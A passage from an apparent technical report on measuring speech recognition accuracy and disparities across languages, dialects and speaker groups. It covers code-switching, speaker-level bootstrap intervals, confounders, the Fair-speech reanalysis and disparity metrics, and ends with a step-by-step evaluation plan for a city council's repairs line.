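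Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, recommend adding a tone error rate for tonal languages. For languages with click consonants, such as Xhosa and Zulu, they want testers to report click errors separately, because a missing click can matter more than an ordinary misspelling. They offer no new measurements, so it is still unclear how often systems make these mistakes.

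### Speakers who mix languages

Many people switch languages within a conversation or a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a Swahili speaker in Nairobi who mixes in English. A system trained mostly on text in one language at a time assigns such a sentence a low probability, and may therefore choose the wrong words.

AssemblyAI tested code-switching mainly on audio made by joining a read sentence in English to one in German, Spanish, French, Italian or Portuguese. Its own model had an average WER of 6.2%, compared with 8.6% for Scribe v2, 44.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe and 49.4% for Nova-3.

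A system that transcribes one of a clip's two languages and drops the other should have an error rate near 50%. In one published example, Nova-3 transcribed the Italian sentence and left out the English one, which made up 14 of the clip's 25 words. Scribe v2 made the same mistake on that clip. In an example from the live test, the speaker switched from Spanish to English, and Deepgram's Flux Multi wrote the second sentence in German.

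Nova-3 Multi, the multilingual version of Deepgram's Nova-3, had an average WER of 17.1% on code-switching in AssemblyAI's live test. On calls in English it had a higher WER than plain Nova-3, at 10.3% against 8.6%, so a customer has to estimate how many callers are likely to switch languages.

The better systems also make fewer errors on joined sentences than on real conversation. Only one of AssemblyAI's 16 sets, a collection of conversations in Spanish and English, contains natural speech. AssemblyAI's model averaged a 5.3% error rate on the other 15 sets and 19.7% on that one. Because the conversations are one-sixteenth of the average, the headline figure of 6.2% mostly reflects accuracy on joined sentences.

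Testers also disagree about what a correct transcript of mixed speech looks like. Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report* (2026) compares 14 services on unscripted conversations in Indian languages, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. One of its scores measures whether English words in Indian speech are preserved in the transcript. A system that writes "data backup" in Hindi letters scores zero on this measure, while the *Voice of India* method would accept either script.

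Each rule suits a different user. Software that searches transcripts for "backup" needs the Latin spelling, but many Hindi readers would find a transcript in one script easier to read. On Humyn Labs' score, Nova-3 ranks first at 0.906 out of 1, and a model from the Indian company Sarvam ranks near the bottom at 0.161. A buyer who ignored the rule could wrongly conclude that Sarvam's model fails to recognize English words.

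Humyn Labs' overall ranking by WER, like AssemblyAI's means for systems with missing results, compares systems that were not all scored on the same data. Scribe v2 is first with 8.5% on 331 recordings. Nova-3 is second with 13.7%, but it was scored on only 63 recordings, partly because it covers fewer of the languages.

### German, Austrian and Swiss speech

An error rate for "German" usually describes standard German. CASABLANCA, the Austrian software company, ran seven systems on its 1,000 German clips and found WERs from 5.6% for Cohere Transcribe to 10.1% for Scribe v2. The dialect column in its results is still empty. The company has collected recordings from every major dialect region of Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but it has no checked reference transcripts for them, and has set up a website where local people can supply them. It expects dialect to reduce accuracy significantly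 but has not yet measured this.

The reference transcripts will be hard to produce because Swiss German has no single standard spelling and Swiss people normally write standard German. A correct transcript might follow the sounds or translate them into standard German. A system that writes fluent standard German would score well against a translation and very badly against a transcript that follows the sounds. The website also shows volunteers a first draft by Whisper Large v3, and if they keep its wording, the references will favour Whisper.

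Even for standard German, the figures vary by tester. Scribe v2's WER was 2.27% on the leaderboard, 4.4% in AssemblyAI's test and 10.1% in CASABLANCA's. This range of nearly eight points is much larger than the one-point difference between Scribe v2's best and worst languages on the leaderboard. CASABLANCA averages the error rates of individual clips, which gives short clips more weight and may explain part of its higher figure.

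Two speech recognition models had higher error rates on African recordings of French than on French audiobooks. Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 5.4% on the audiobooks and 9.3% on the African recordings in *AfriVox*. Nvidia's Canary had rates of 4.1% and 9.7%. The African recordings total only half an hour from nine speakers, and they differ from the audiobooks in more than accent.

Very low error rates for a regional variety need as much caution as high ones. Humyn Labs reports that Scribe v2 had error rates of 0.65% to 1.45% on unscripted conversations in Argentinian, Peruvian and Venezuelan Spanish. Professional transcribers had error rates of 5–6% on the Switchboard phone calls, so a rate below 1% on overlapping speech is hard to believe. One possible reason for the low rates is that the reference transcripts began as drafts from a similar system, but Humyn Labs doesn't explain in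 its report how its transcribers worked.

### What "supports 100 languages" means

When a service claims to support a language, it usually means that it accepts audio in that language and tries to transcribe it, without guaranteeing any particular accuracy. Whisper Large v3 would fail the 60% error rate cut-off that AssemblyAI uses in its live test in five of the eight languages in the *AfriVox* table: Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, Shona and Amharic.

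A long list of supported languages isn't evidence of poor accuracy either. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages, had error rates of 17% to 24% in Swahili, Shona and Amharic, far below Whisper's. Another version of it was slightly more accurate than Whisper on the leaderboard's five European languages, but less accurate in English, with a WER of 8.14% compared with Whisper's 7.44%.

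The same claim can also cover different conditions. A vendor may support a language for recorded files but not live audio, or only when the customer specifies the language in advance, as Nova-3's results in Japanese suggest. Cunningham and colleagues add that a label such as "Portuguese" does not account for regional accents, informal styles and mixed speech. A service that lists Portuguese may transcribe a Lisbon newsreader well but fail on speech from rural Brazil.

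Buyers have no independent accuracy figures for most of the languages that the longest lists include. The leaderboard covers English, five other European languages and Hindi, *AfriVox* covers 20 languages and *PazaBench* covers 39. Together they cover at most 66 languages, while Meta says its model covers 1,676.

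## How can a real gap be told from chance and from differences between recordings?

When a system makes more errors for one speaker group than for another, it may be worse at transcribing that group's speech. But that group's sample may also happen to include a few people whose speech is unusually hard to transcribe, or the two groups may have been recorded in different conditions. Testing more people reduces the role of chance, but it doesn't remove systematic differences between the recordings.

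### Why the speaker is the unit that counts

A thousand clips from four people are weak evidence of how accurately a service transcribes anyone else. Each person has the same voice and accent in every clip, and often uses the same microphone, so someone with many errors in one clip will probably have many in the next.

In the earlier example, three speakers have error rates of 7% and a fourth has 25%, for an average of 11.5%. Suppose each of them recorded 250 ten-word clips. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in this average is the bootstrap, the resampling method behind AssemblyAI's confidence intervals. It creates many new test sets by drawing items at random from the original, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 95% of the resulting averages form the interval.

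If the software draws individual clips, about a quarter of each sample comes from the fourth speaker, and the interval runs from about 10.7% to 12.3%. If it draws whole speakers, the fourth is missing from nearly a third of the samples and appears at least twice in about a quarter of them, so the interval runs from 7% to 20.5%. The wide interval gives a better idea of how little we can learn about the group from these four people, because the narrow one describes only them.

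In *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, Liu and Peng (2019) simulated two systems whose true error rates differed by half a percentage point. A correct 95% interval should contain the true difference in 95% of simulations. When errors were strongly correlated within blocks of 30 clips, as one speaker's errors might be, intervals computed by resampling individual clips contained it only 41% of the time. Resampling whole blocks raised this to 96%.

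They also compared two versions of a real system on the AMI meetings, where the newer version's word error rate (WER) was 1.80 points lower. Resampling individual clips gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points. Resampling each speaker in each meeting as a block gave 1.51 to 2.09, about twice as wide. Both intervals exclude zero, so the improvement counts as real by either method. With the same spreads, an improvement of 0.2 points would have counted as real only when resampling clips.

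Narrow intervals can also make contradictory gaps between speaker groups look significant. *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) compared men and women on two parts of the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, which have only 40 and 33 speakers. When the researchers resampled clips, men's error rate was significantly lower than women's on one part (by 14%) and significantly higher on the other (by 34%). Neither difference was significant when they allowed for differences between individual speakers.

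Researchers still often calculate intervals by resampling clips instead of speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare ethnic groups on Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands. It reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has an error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers, with an interval of about 0.3 points either way. The clips came from 180 people. If the standard deviation between those people were 8 points, the margin would be 1.2 points, four times as wide. AssemblyAI resamples audio files, so its intervals are probably too narrow wherever one speaker supplied several files.

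### The speaker-level bootstrap, step by step

To put an interval on the gap between two speaker groups, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Score every clip, and add up each speaker's errors and reference words.
2. From the first group, draw as many speakers as it has, at random and with replacement. A speaker drawn twice counts twice, with all their clips.
3. Do the same for the second group.
4. Calculate each group's error rate from the drawn speakers, and subtract one from the other.
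5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 1,000 times and sort the gaps. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% interval.

To compare two systems on the same speakers, the tester draws one set of speakers in each round and scores both systems on it. A speaker who is hard for both systems then affects both error rates, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference between them.

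The method requires speaker labels. If a collection lacks them, a tester can estimate from the data which clips belong together and resample those blocks, as *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with very few speakers, because it can only resample the speakers in the test. With four speakers per group, its interval is typically about 30% narrower than it should be. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) reports a test on oral-history interviews with eight people, in which resampling interviewees gave a narrower interval than resampling recordings. The paper warns against treating the narrower interval as stronger evidence.

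An exact test is a useful check when there are few speakers. Suppose all six speakers in a comparison do better with system A than with system B. If the systems were equally good, each speaker would be equally likely to do better with either one. Only two of the 64 possible patterns have all six speakers doing better with the same system, so the probability of such a result by chance is 2/64, or 3.1%. If one speaker did clearly better with B, the result would normally not be significant.

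*Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) compared ways of adapting a model to speech slurred by a motor disorder. Recognition was more accurate with one method for five of six speakers and with the other method for the sixth. The difference was significant in the pooled average, where the sixth speaker had little weight because their transcripts were short. It was not significant when all six speakers counted equally, or in the exact test.

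### How many speakers does a test need?

Let σ be the standard deviation of error rates between speakers in the same group, and let each group have *n* speakers. The 95% interval on the gap is then the measured gap plus or minus

$$1.96 \times \sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose error rates within each group have a standard deviation between speakers (σ) of 8 percentage points. With four speakers per group, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the groups is 11 points either way. Correcting for the uncertainty of estimating σ from so few people widens it to about 14 points, so a measured gap of 10 points would be compatible with no real gap.

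A tester planning a study can turn the calculation around. To detect a true gap of δ points in 80% of tests, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

speakers. For a gap of 5 points and a σ of 8, that comes to about 41 speakers per group. The table gives other cases with the same σ.

| Speakers per group | 95% margin on the gap | Smallest true gap that 80% of tests would detect |
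|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±11 points (±14 corrected) | about 16 points |
| 10 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 41 | ±3.5 points | 5 points |
| 100 | ±2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 250 | ±1.4 points | 2 points |

The σ of 8 is an assumption, and a tester should estimate σ from a pilot. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) consider a σ of 15 points reasonable for Fair-speech and calculate that detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. At that σ, detecting a 5-point gap would take about 142 per group.

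Recording more speech from each person helps much less. If a typical speaker has an error rate of 10% and errors fall independently within each person's speech, detecting the 5-point gap would take 46 speakers per group with 100 words from each, and 41 with 1,000 words from each.

These numbers cast doubt on some published findings. Scott and colleagues had four speakers per ethnic group in the Pacific Northwest and report that the differences in error rates between groups, such as 20% against 15%, were highly significant, with a p-value below 0.1%. For a simple comparison of four speakers with four others to reach that level, σ would have to be about 1.2 points or lower. An exact test couldn't reach it, because eight people can be split into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

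### Differences between the recordings

A study with hundreds of speakers can still be wrong if the groups' recordings differ in something that affects accuracy. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. Common ones in speech recognition are background noise, the microphone, the topic and vocabulary, speaking rate, and whether people read aloud or speak freely.

In a large test, even a mild confounder can produce a misleading gap between groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng simulated two groups for whom a system was equally accurate, then added a condition that raised errors by about 11%. When the condition affected 70% of one group's clips and 30% of the other's, an ordinary bootstrap wrongly found a significant gap in 30% of simulations. With a split of 90% to 10%, it did so in 83%.

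Testers have several ways to deal with this:

- **Matching speakers.** The Stanford audit did this by age and sex. Matching is easy to explain, but it discards recordings that have no partner. Herron and colleagues add that the audit balanced age and sex separately and not in combination. Two groups can each be half male and half young, and yet one may have mostly young men and the other mostly young women.
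- **Using identical texts.** The audit's test of shared phrases ruled out differences in wording this way. A tester should check that everyone really did say the same words. Ginjala and colleagues describe the Fair-speech speakers as reading the same sentences, and infer that any gap must come from the sound or the model. But according to Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, which introduced the collection, the speakers answered broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, in their own words.
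- **Filtering by noise.** Herron and colleagues dropped recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio below 10 decibels, which means that the speech had less than ten times the power of the background.
- **Regression.** A statistical model can estimate the effects of group, noise and other factors at the same time, without discarding recordings.

### A regression with speaker effects

Liu, Veliche and Peng propose a model in which the number of errors in clip *j* of speaker *i* follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts, with an expected value λ<sub>ij</sub>:

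$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{g(i)} + \theta^{\top} x_{ij} + r_i, \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_r^2)$$

N<sub>ij</sub> is the number of reference words in the clip, and μ<sub>g(i)</sub> is the effect of the speaker's group. The list x<sub>ij</sub> contains the measured confounders, such as noise level or speaking rate, and θ contains their effects. The term r<sub>i</sub> is the speaker's tendency to have more or fewer errors than the group, which the model treats as a random draw from a normal distribution. Because all clips from one person share the same r<sub>i</sub>, the model treats them as related evidence.

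Because the model works with logarithms, effects multiply. If a group's basic error rate is 5%, a ten-word clip has 0.5 expected errors. Noise that raises errors by 40% brings this to 0.7, and a speaker effect of 0.3 on the log scale adds another 35%, for about 0.94. Exponentiating the difference between two groups' μ values gives the ratio of their error rates under equal conditions.

In simulations with no true gap, 100 speakers per group and considerable variation between speakers, the ordinary bootstrap gave a significant result 43% of the time. The regression with a speaker term did so 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

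The Poisson distribution suits errors that occur one at a time, but some systems produce long runs of invented words. *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (2026) therefore describes a version with speaker effects that models insertions separately from other errors.

A regression can't separate factors that always occur together. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, tested YouTube's captions on 278 speakers from seven Latin American countries or territories. Error rates ranged from 16% for Puerto Rico, where the sample was five women, to 24% for Argentina. All the Mexican recordings were TEDx talks and all the others came from a collection of mostly scripted sentences, so no statistical model can separate the effect of a Mexican accent from the effect of a TEDx recording.

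A gap may still exist even if it is not significant after such controls. In *Transcribing Diverse Voices*, Weilinghoff ran Whisper models on 60 Nigerian and 60 Scottish recordings. In a regression with a random effect for each file and controls for recording quality, type of speech and other factors, the difference between the two varieties of English was not significant. The estimated gap was 8 points in favour of the Scottish recordings, with a margin of about 15 points either way, so the result is consistent with no gap but also with a gap of 20 points.

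### Which gaps in Fair-speech held up?

Meta built Fair-speech to measure differences between speaker groups. It has about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, who reported their age, gender, ethnicity, income and first language. Veliche and colleagues found large gaps on nearly every trait, some of them odd. Error rates were far higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for people slightly older, and higher for native English speakers than for non-native ones.

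Herron and colleagues reanalysed the collection with three other models, including Whisper's medium-sized one. They removed noisy recordings and outliers, averaged by speaker, and found similar gaps when they looked at one trait at a time. They then compared only groups that differed in a single trait and matched on all the others. The table compares the result with Meta's original figures for Whisper's small model.

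| Comparison | Published WER | After matching on the other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 13.3% / 5.2% | no consistent gap |
| Ages 31–45 / 46–65 | 12.5% / 5.1% | no consistent gap |
| Income $50,000–100,000 / above | 10.9% / 5.6% | no consistent gap |
| Native / non-native English | 9.5% / 5.6% | only Black native speakers did worse |
| Black / white | 17.0% / 4.5% | gap remained |

Herron and colleagues say an unbalanced mix of speakers caused the gaps that disappeared. Men in Fair-speech are far more likely to be Black than women are, so the comparison of men with women was partly a comparison of Black speakers with others. The comparison of native with non-native speakers had the same problem. Once the researchers separated native English speakers by ethnicity, Black speakers had the highest error rate in all three models.

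Allowing for differences between individuals had not revealed this. Veliche and colleagues had already fitted a regression with speaker effects to the results of one of Meta's own models, and it put men's error rate 39% above women's, with an interval of 26% to 53%. But they examined one trait at a time, so the regression did not account for ethnicity when it compared men and women.

But the mix of speakers can't explain the whole gender gap. With Whisper's small model, the clip-weighted average error rate for everyone except Black speakers was about 5.2%. Even if every clip from a Black speaker had come from a man, men's average would have been about 12.8%, still below the 13.3% that Meta measured. So men probably did worse than women within at least some ethnic groups. A few people with extreme error rates may be responsible. Herron and colleagues found speakers whose average error rate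 was above 100%, and their outlier filter would have removed them.

Matching on every trait also leaves very small groups, because the published categories for gender, age, ethnicity and income make 168 combinations, with an average of 3.5 speakers each. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that the large published gaps by age and gender mostly did not come from age and gender themselves, but it could easily have missed a gap of a few points. The gap for Black speakers is the best-supported result because it remained after this matching and appears in several models and earlier studies.

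### When controlling for conditions hides part of the gap

Removing noisy recordings makes groups more comparable, but some people live and work in noisier places. Herron and colleagues note that low-income speakers in Fair-speech are more likely to have poor recording conditions. If a tester removes those recordings, the result no longer describes the service those speakers get.

Suppose noise raises a system's error rate from 8% to 20% for everyone, and that 30% of one group's calls are noisy but only 10% of another's. The groups' error rates are then 11.6% and 9.2%. A regression that controls for noise would show no difference in accuracy between the groups, but the first group would still get 2.4 more errors per hundred words. That gap matters to a company choosing a service for its callers. A developer trying to reduce it also needs to know that the cause is noise, because training on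 more recordings of that group's accent wouldn't help.

The same recording conditions can also affect groups differently. When Ginjala and colleagues added background noise to recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian-accented English rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian speakers fell from 4.6% to 3.9%. The Canadian group had only 99 clips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but testing only clean audio would have shown a gap of 3 points instead of 7. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that phone-network compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Testing only studio-quality audio would miss any resulting gap.

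Controlling for speaking style raises a similar problem. In the YouTube study, the differences between countries were no longer significant once the regression included loudness. This correction makes sense if the quieter speakers sat further from the microphone. But Jimenez and Kern point out that some dialects may be softer or louder than others, in which case the correction removes part of the effect of dialect. Controlling for speaking rate or vocabulary carries the same risk.

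Whether to control for a recording condition depends on where it came from. Scott and colleagues note that audio quality varies in the CORAAL interviews with Black speakers. Noise from a linguist's old recorder won't be present when Black customers call a phone service, so a tester should remove its effect. Street noise behind a caller is part of ordinary use, so the test should keep it.

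## What should an evaluation measure and report to show the spread?

Suppose a city council wants automatic transcripts of calls to its housing-repairs line. It tests two services on callers from four speaker groups and gets the following word error rates (WERs). All the figures are invented.

| Speaker group | Share of words | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 5% | 9% |
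| Group 2 | 15% | 6% | 9% |
| Group 3 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Group 4 | 5% | 24% | 12% |
| **Pooled average** | | **6.5%** | **9.25%** |
| **Equal-weight average** | | **11%** | **10%** |
| **Worst group** | | **24%** | **12%** |

Service A makes fewer errors overall and for three of the four groups, but service B makes half as many as A for group 4. The two averages rank the services differently, and neither measures how much a service's error rate varies between groups.

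### Measures of spread

Testers can choose among several measures of unevenness. With WER<sub>g</sub> for the error rate of group *g* and G for the number of groups, the main candidates are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{gap} &= \max_g \text{WER}_g - \min_g \text{WER}_g \\[4pt]
\text{ratio} &= \frac{\max_g \text{WER}_g}{\min_g \text{WER}_g} \\[4pt]
\text{worst-group error rate} &= \max_g \text{WER}_g \\[4pt]
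\text{standard deviation} &= \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \left(\text{WER}_g - \overline{\text{WER}}\right)^2} \\[4pt]
\text{failed clips in group } g &= \frac{\text{clips with more than half the words wrong}}{\text{all clips}}
\end{aligned}$$

The bar marks the equal-weight average. The share of failed clips requires an error rate for every clip. Suppose each group supplied 300 clips, and service A got more than half the words wrong in 45 of group 4's clips and service B in 6. The council's results are then:

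| Measure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 19 points | 3 points |
| Ratio | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Worst-group error rate | 24% | 12% |
| Standard deviation between groups | 7.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Failed clips in group 4 | 15% | 2% |

B does better on all five measures here, but each can mislead. The gap, ratio and standard deviation all improve when a service gets worse for the people it served best. If B's error rate rose to 12% for every group, the gap and standard deviation would fall to zero, even though three groups had lost accuracy and none had gained. Lin and colleagues warn that a narrow gap doesn't make a system fair if it does badly for everyone.

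The worst-group error rate can't improve in this way, but it leaves out every other group. The standard deviation, like the equal-weight average, depends on how the tester divides people into groups.

The share of failed clips measures how often a caller gets a useless transcript. In the Stanford audit, Black and white speakers differed much more sharply on this measure than on average error rates. But the share depends on clip length, because a single error makes a one-word reply a failed clip, while a garbled minute is not enough to make a ten-minute call count as failed. Testers should therefore cut every group's recordings to similar lengths.

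### Why the gap can shrink while the ratio grows

The Stanford audit found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a later test found 14% and 7%, the gap would have shrunk from 16 points to 7. But the ratio would have grown from 1.8 to 2.0, because the error rate would have fallen by 60% for Black speakers and by 63% for white speakers.

Both figures are correct, so a vendor could honestly report that the disparity had shrunk and a critic that it had grown. The gap is the number of extra errors per hundred words, which matters to the people affected by the transcripts. The ratio compares developers' progress with each group, and it stays the same if a new model cuts everyone's errors by the same proportion. The ratio also depends on whether the tester counts wrong words or right ones. Black speakers had 80% as many words transcribed correctly as white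 speakers in the first test and 92% as many in the second, which is a smaller disparity.

A ratio alone also doesn't show how bad the transcripts were. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, has called for rigorous audits of speech recognition. Its brief cites error rates 1.1 to 3.4 times as high for speakers of Black American English as for speakers of White American English, according to Compare the Cloud's *Leading Tech Policy Group Calls for Urgent Review of Speech Recognition Technology*. A ratio of 3.4 could mean 2% against 6.8%, which many users would tolerate, or 20% against 68%. Reporting both error rates lets readers calculate the gap and the ratio, whereas neither of those is enough to recover the error rates.

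The choice of comparison group matters as well. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared measures of performance and bias on five Dutch systems. In one experiment they trained a model on recordings of adult native speakers, and then trained it again with altered copies of the same recordings, a common way to make a model cope with more kinds of speech. They tested both versions on children, teenagers, older adults and two groups of non-native speakers talking to a machine. The altered copies lowered the error rate for all five groups, by 12 points for native teenagers and by 4 to 10 points for the others. The measures of bias nevertheless moved in different directions:

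| Average difference between the groups and… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| the best group, in points | 13.2 | 18.7 |
| the best group, relative to its error rate | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| adult native speakers on the phone, in points | 25.5 | 21.5 |
| adult native speakers, relative to their error rate | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Bias rose on two measures, fell on one and stayed the same on another. Bias relative to the best group, the native teenagers, rose because recognition had improved most for them. In the same tests, a small Whisper model had by far the lowest bias relative to adult native speakers, at 0.03, but the highest average error rate of the five systems, about 56%. It seemed fair because its error rate for the adult native speakers was also high, at 54%.

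Patel and colleagues recommend breaking error rates down by group and type of speech, and reporting the median, the standard deviation and a relative measure against the best group. The breakdown is the most useful of these. The relative measure would have counted against a change that helped everyone, and a median can hide a badly served group. In the council's test, the median error rate across the four groups is 7.5% for A and 9.5% for B, so A has the lower median even though its error rate for one group is 24%.

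### Which buyer should choose which service?

A market-research firm whose staff correct every transcript should, like the publisher in the earlier example, choose A if its recordings have the same mix of speakers. In 100,000 words, B would leave 2,750 more errors to fix.

The council should probably choose B. The service's errors harm callers, and a tenant in group 4 whose address comes out wrong may wait for a plumber who never arrives. With B, group 1 would get four more errors per hundred words, and it speaks most of the words, so the council should state that trade-off openly. If the repairs line couldn't work with an error rate of 9%, the council should test more services instead of choosing either.

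If the other three groups keep their proportions, A has the lower pooled average as long as group 4 speaks less than about 23% of the words. Sending group 4 to B and everyone else to A would give a pooled average of 5.9% and a worst-group error rate of 12%, but would require maintaining two contracts.

### What word error rate leaves out

All of these measures are based on WER, so they can't distinguish a service that gets names wrong from one that gets "the" wrong. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) examined an open-source system's transcripts of unscripted speech by young British men. Most words were right, but every transcript contained substantial errors. About 60% of the errors were substitutions, which are especially likely to change the meaning. Missing and added words were mostly small grammatical words and hesitations.

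Where software acts on the transcript, a tester can score the critical values directly:

$$\text{value recovery} = \frac{\text{values that can be worked out from the transcript}}{\text{values the speakers said}}$$

Voice Code Bench uses this score. Whisper Large v3 scored 87.3% and Nvidia's Parakeet scored 78.8%, though both had WERs near 10%. A language model judges whether a value is recoverable. According to Zhong and Bezzam, this model is a fixed, public version, so anyone can rerun the scoring and updates to the model can't change the results.

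In August 2026 the testing firm Vals AI ran 17 systems on the same 300 recordings. Its *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) also reports the share of recordings in which each system got every value right.

| System | Word accuracy | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 94.5% | 77.1% | 30.3% |
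| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 94.1% | 91.4% | 67.7% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 (streaming) | 90.5% | 88.0% | 59.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 80.7% | 37.3% |

AssemblyAI's model got four more words per hundred right than Nova-3 but lost nearly twice as many values. The last column is low for every system because a recording contains about five values on average and one mistake fails the whole recording.

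Average value recovery also hides a spread. Across the 17 systems, mean recovery was 98–99% for dates, plain numbers and percentages, but 62% for email addresses, 57% for postal addresses and 46% for web addresses. The council needs postal addresses most. GPT-Live-Transcribe, the overall leader, recovered 55% of them and Nova-3 recovered 67.5%. These percentages imply that the test had only 40 postal addresses, so the difference is five addresses, and the council should record more addresses before relying on it. The scripts are also invented workplace speech. In AssemblyAI's own test of names, dates and phone numbers, Universal-3.5 Pro was close to the best system, but it came last here.

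Software can count some other serious failures with simple rules. Mansoor and colleagues flag missing speech when a transcript omits five or more words in a row, invented text when a system produces text for a clip with no speech, and the wrong script when most of the letters belong to another one. Such failures may mainly affect one group. Mei and colleagues checked transcripts of people with and without aphasia by hand and found 56 with phrases Whisper had made up, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia. They found no made-up phrases from the other five services.

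Other measures weigh each error by how much it changes the meaning. In another paper called *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) tested six measures on about 185,000 speech samples from five collections, using four open models. They wanted to find which measures reveal the "diversity tax", their term for the burden on people who must change how they speak or keep correcting transcripts to get the service others get. One of the six, the embedding error rate, penalizes a wrong word less when it is close in meaning to the right one. In a 69-word paragraph, writing "snack" for "snake" and writing "this" for "the" each add 1.4 points to the WER, but the embedding error rate counts the second mistake only a tenth as much.

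They then fitted a regression on speaker traits, noise, clip length, collection and model, which explained 29% of the variation in the embedding error rate and 4% of the variation in WER. This evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that WER misses disparities that other measures pick up. The 29% isn't all due to speakers, because the regression also includes the collection and the model. WER also has no upper limit, so a few clips with long runs of invented words can add a lot of variation that no speaker trait would explain. Large gaps between groups do appear in WER when testers average over many clips, as the Stanford audit found.

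Measures of meaning may also add little to WER. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with dysarthria, a disorder that slurs speech. The leading services had a WER of about 1–2% for mild cases, and every service exceeded 51% for severe ones. Two scores of meaning followed WER so closely that they were largely redundant on average, though they identified some transcripts that kept part of the message despite many wrong words. A tester with limited time should therefore add value recovery or a count of invented text before a general score of meaning.

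### The evaluation, step by step

The council could run its test in this order.

1. Define the users and languages. The council should list who calls, in which languages, on what phones and what it will do with the transcripts. Groups should be narrow enough to separate people whom the services treat differently. In the aphasia study, the average WER was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third of six services for the mildest type and last for the most severe, so one ranking for "people with aphasia" would mislead many of them.

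2. Recruit by group. The council should recruit the same number of people from each group, with a similar mix of ages and sexes and enough speakers to tell a gap from chance. If it recruited 400 people in proportion to the calls, only about 20 would come from group 4. With 100 from each group, it can still calculate the pooled average by giving each group's error rate its real weight.

3. Record new audio. No developer can have tuned a system to recordings that didn't exist. People should speak on their own phones in the places they would normally call from, and every group should do the same tasks, such as describing a leak in their own words and then giving an address and a phone number.

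4. Write and check the references. Two people should transcribe each recording without seeing any service's draft, and a third should settle their disagreements and mark the critical values. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that annotators are less accurate with accents they don't share, so at least one transcriber should know how the group speaks. The users can say whether they want a verbatim or a clean transcript. All six people with aphasia whom Mei and colleagues asked preferred the cleanest version, though some saw a use for a fuller one to track their progress in therapy.

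5. Fix the normaliser before scoring. A tester who chooses the rules afterwards may pick the ones that suit a favourite. In the aphasia study, Whisper made significantly fewer errors than Amazon's service with light clean-up of the texts and significantly more with heavy clean-up. Scoring under two sets of rules would reveal such a reversal, and the tester could then report that neither service is the clear winner.

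6. Log each service's version, settings and date. Default settings can fail a group for reasons unrelated to recognition. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing during the long pauses typical of aphasia, so the researchers switched to its continuous mode. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) ran unscripted speech through five systems twice, once with the setting that keeps hesitations and once without. A setting can also help one group and harm another. Alsayegh and Masood found that asking GPT-4o for a verbatim transcript cut its WER on severe dysarthria from 60.1% to as little as 52.9%, mainly by stopping it from drifting into other languages, but such instructions made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on milder speech.

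7. Run all services on the same audio, as close together in time as possible. Alsayegh and Masood ran all eight on 17 and 18 September 2025. The tester should count a refused file as missing words and not drop it. Rev AI's interface rejected recordings shorter than two seconds in the non-native study, and on a phone line those would include many callers saying "yes".

8. Score by speaker. The tester adds up each person's errors and words before calculating group rates, as the speaker-level bootstrap requires.

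9. Publish the full table. For each service and group it should give the number of speakers and words, the WER with its interval, the share of failed clips, the share of values recovered and the number of refused files. Readers can then apply their own weights.

10. Repeat the test when a service changes.

### Versions that change under the same name

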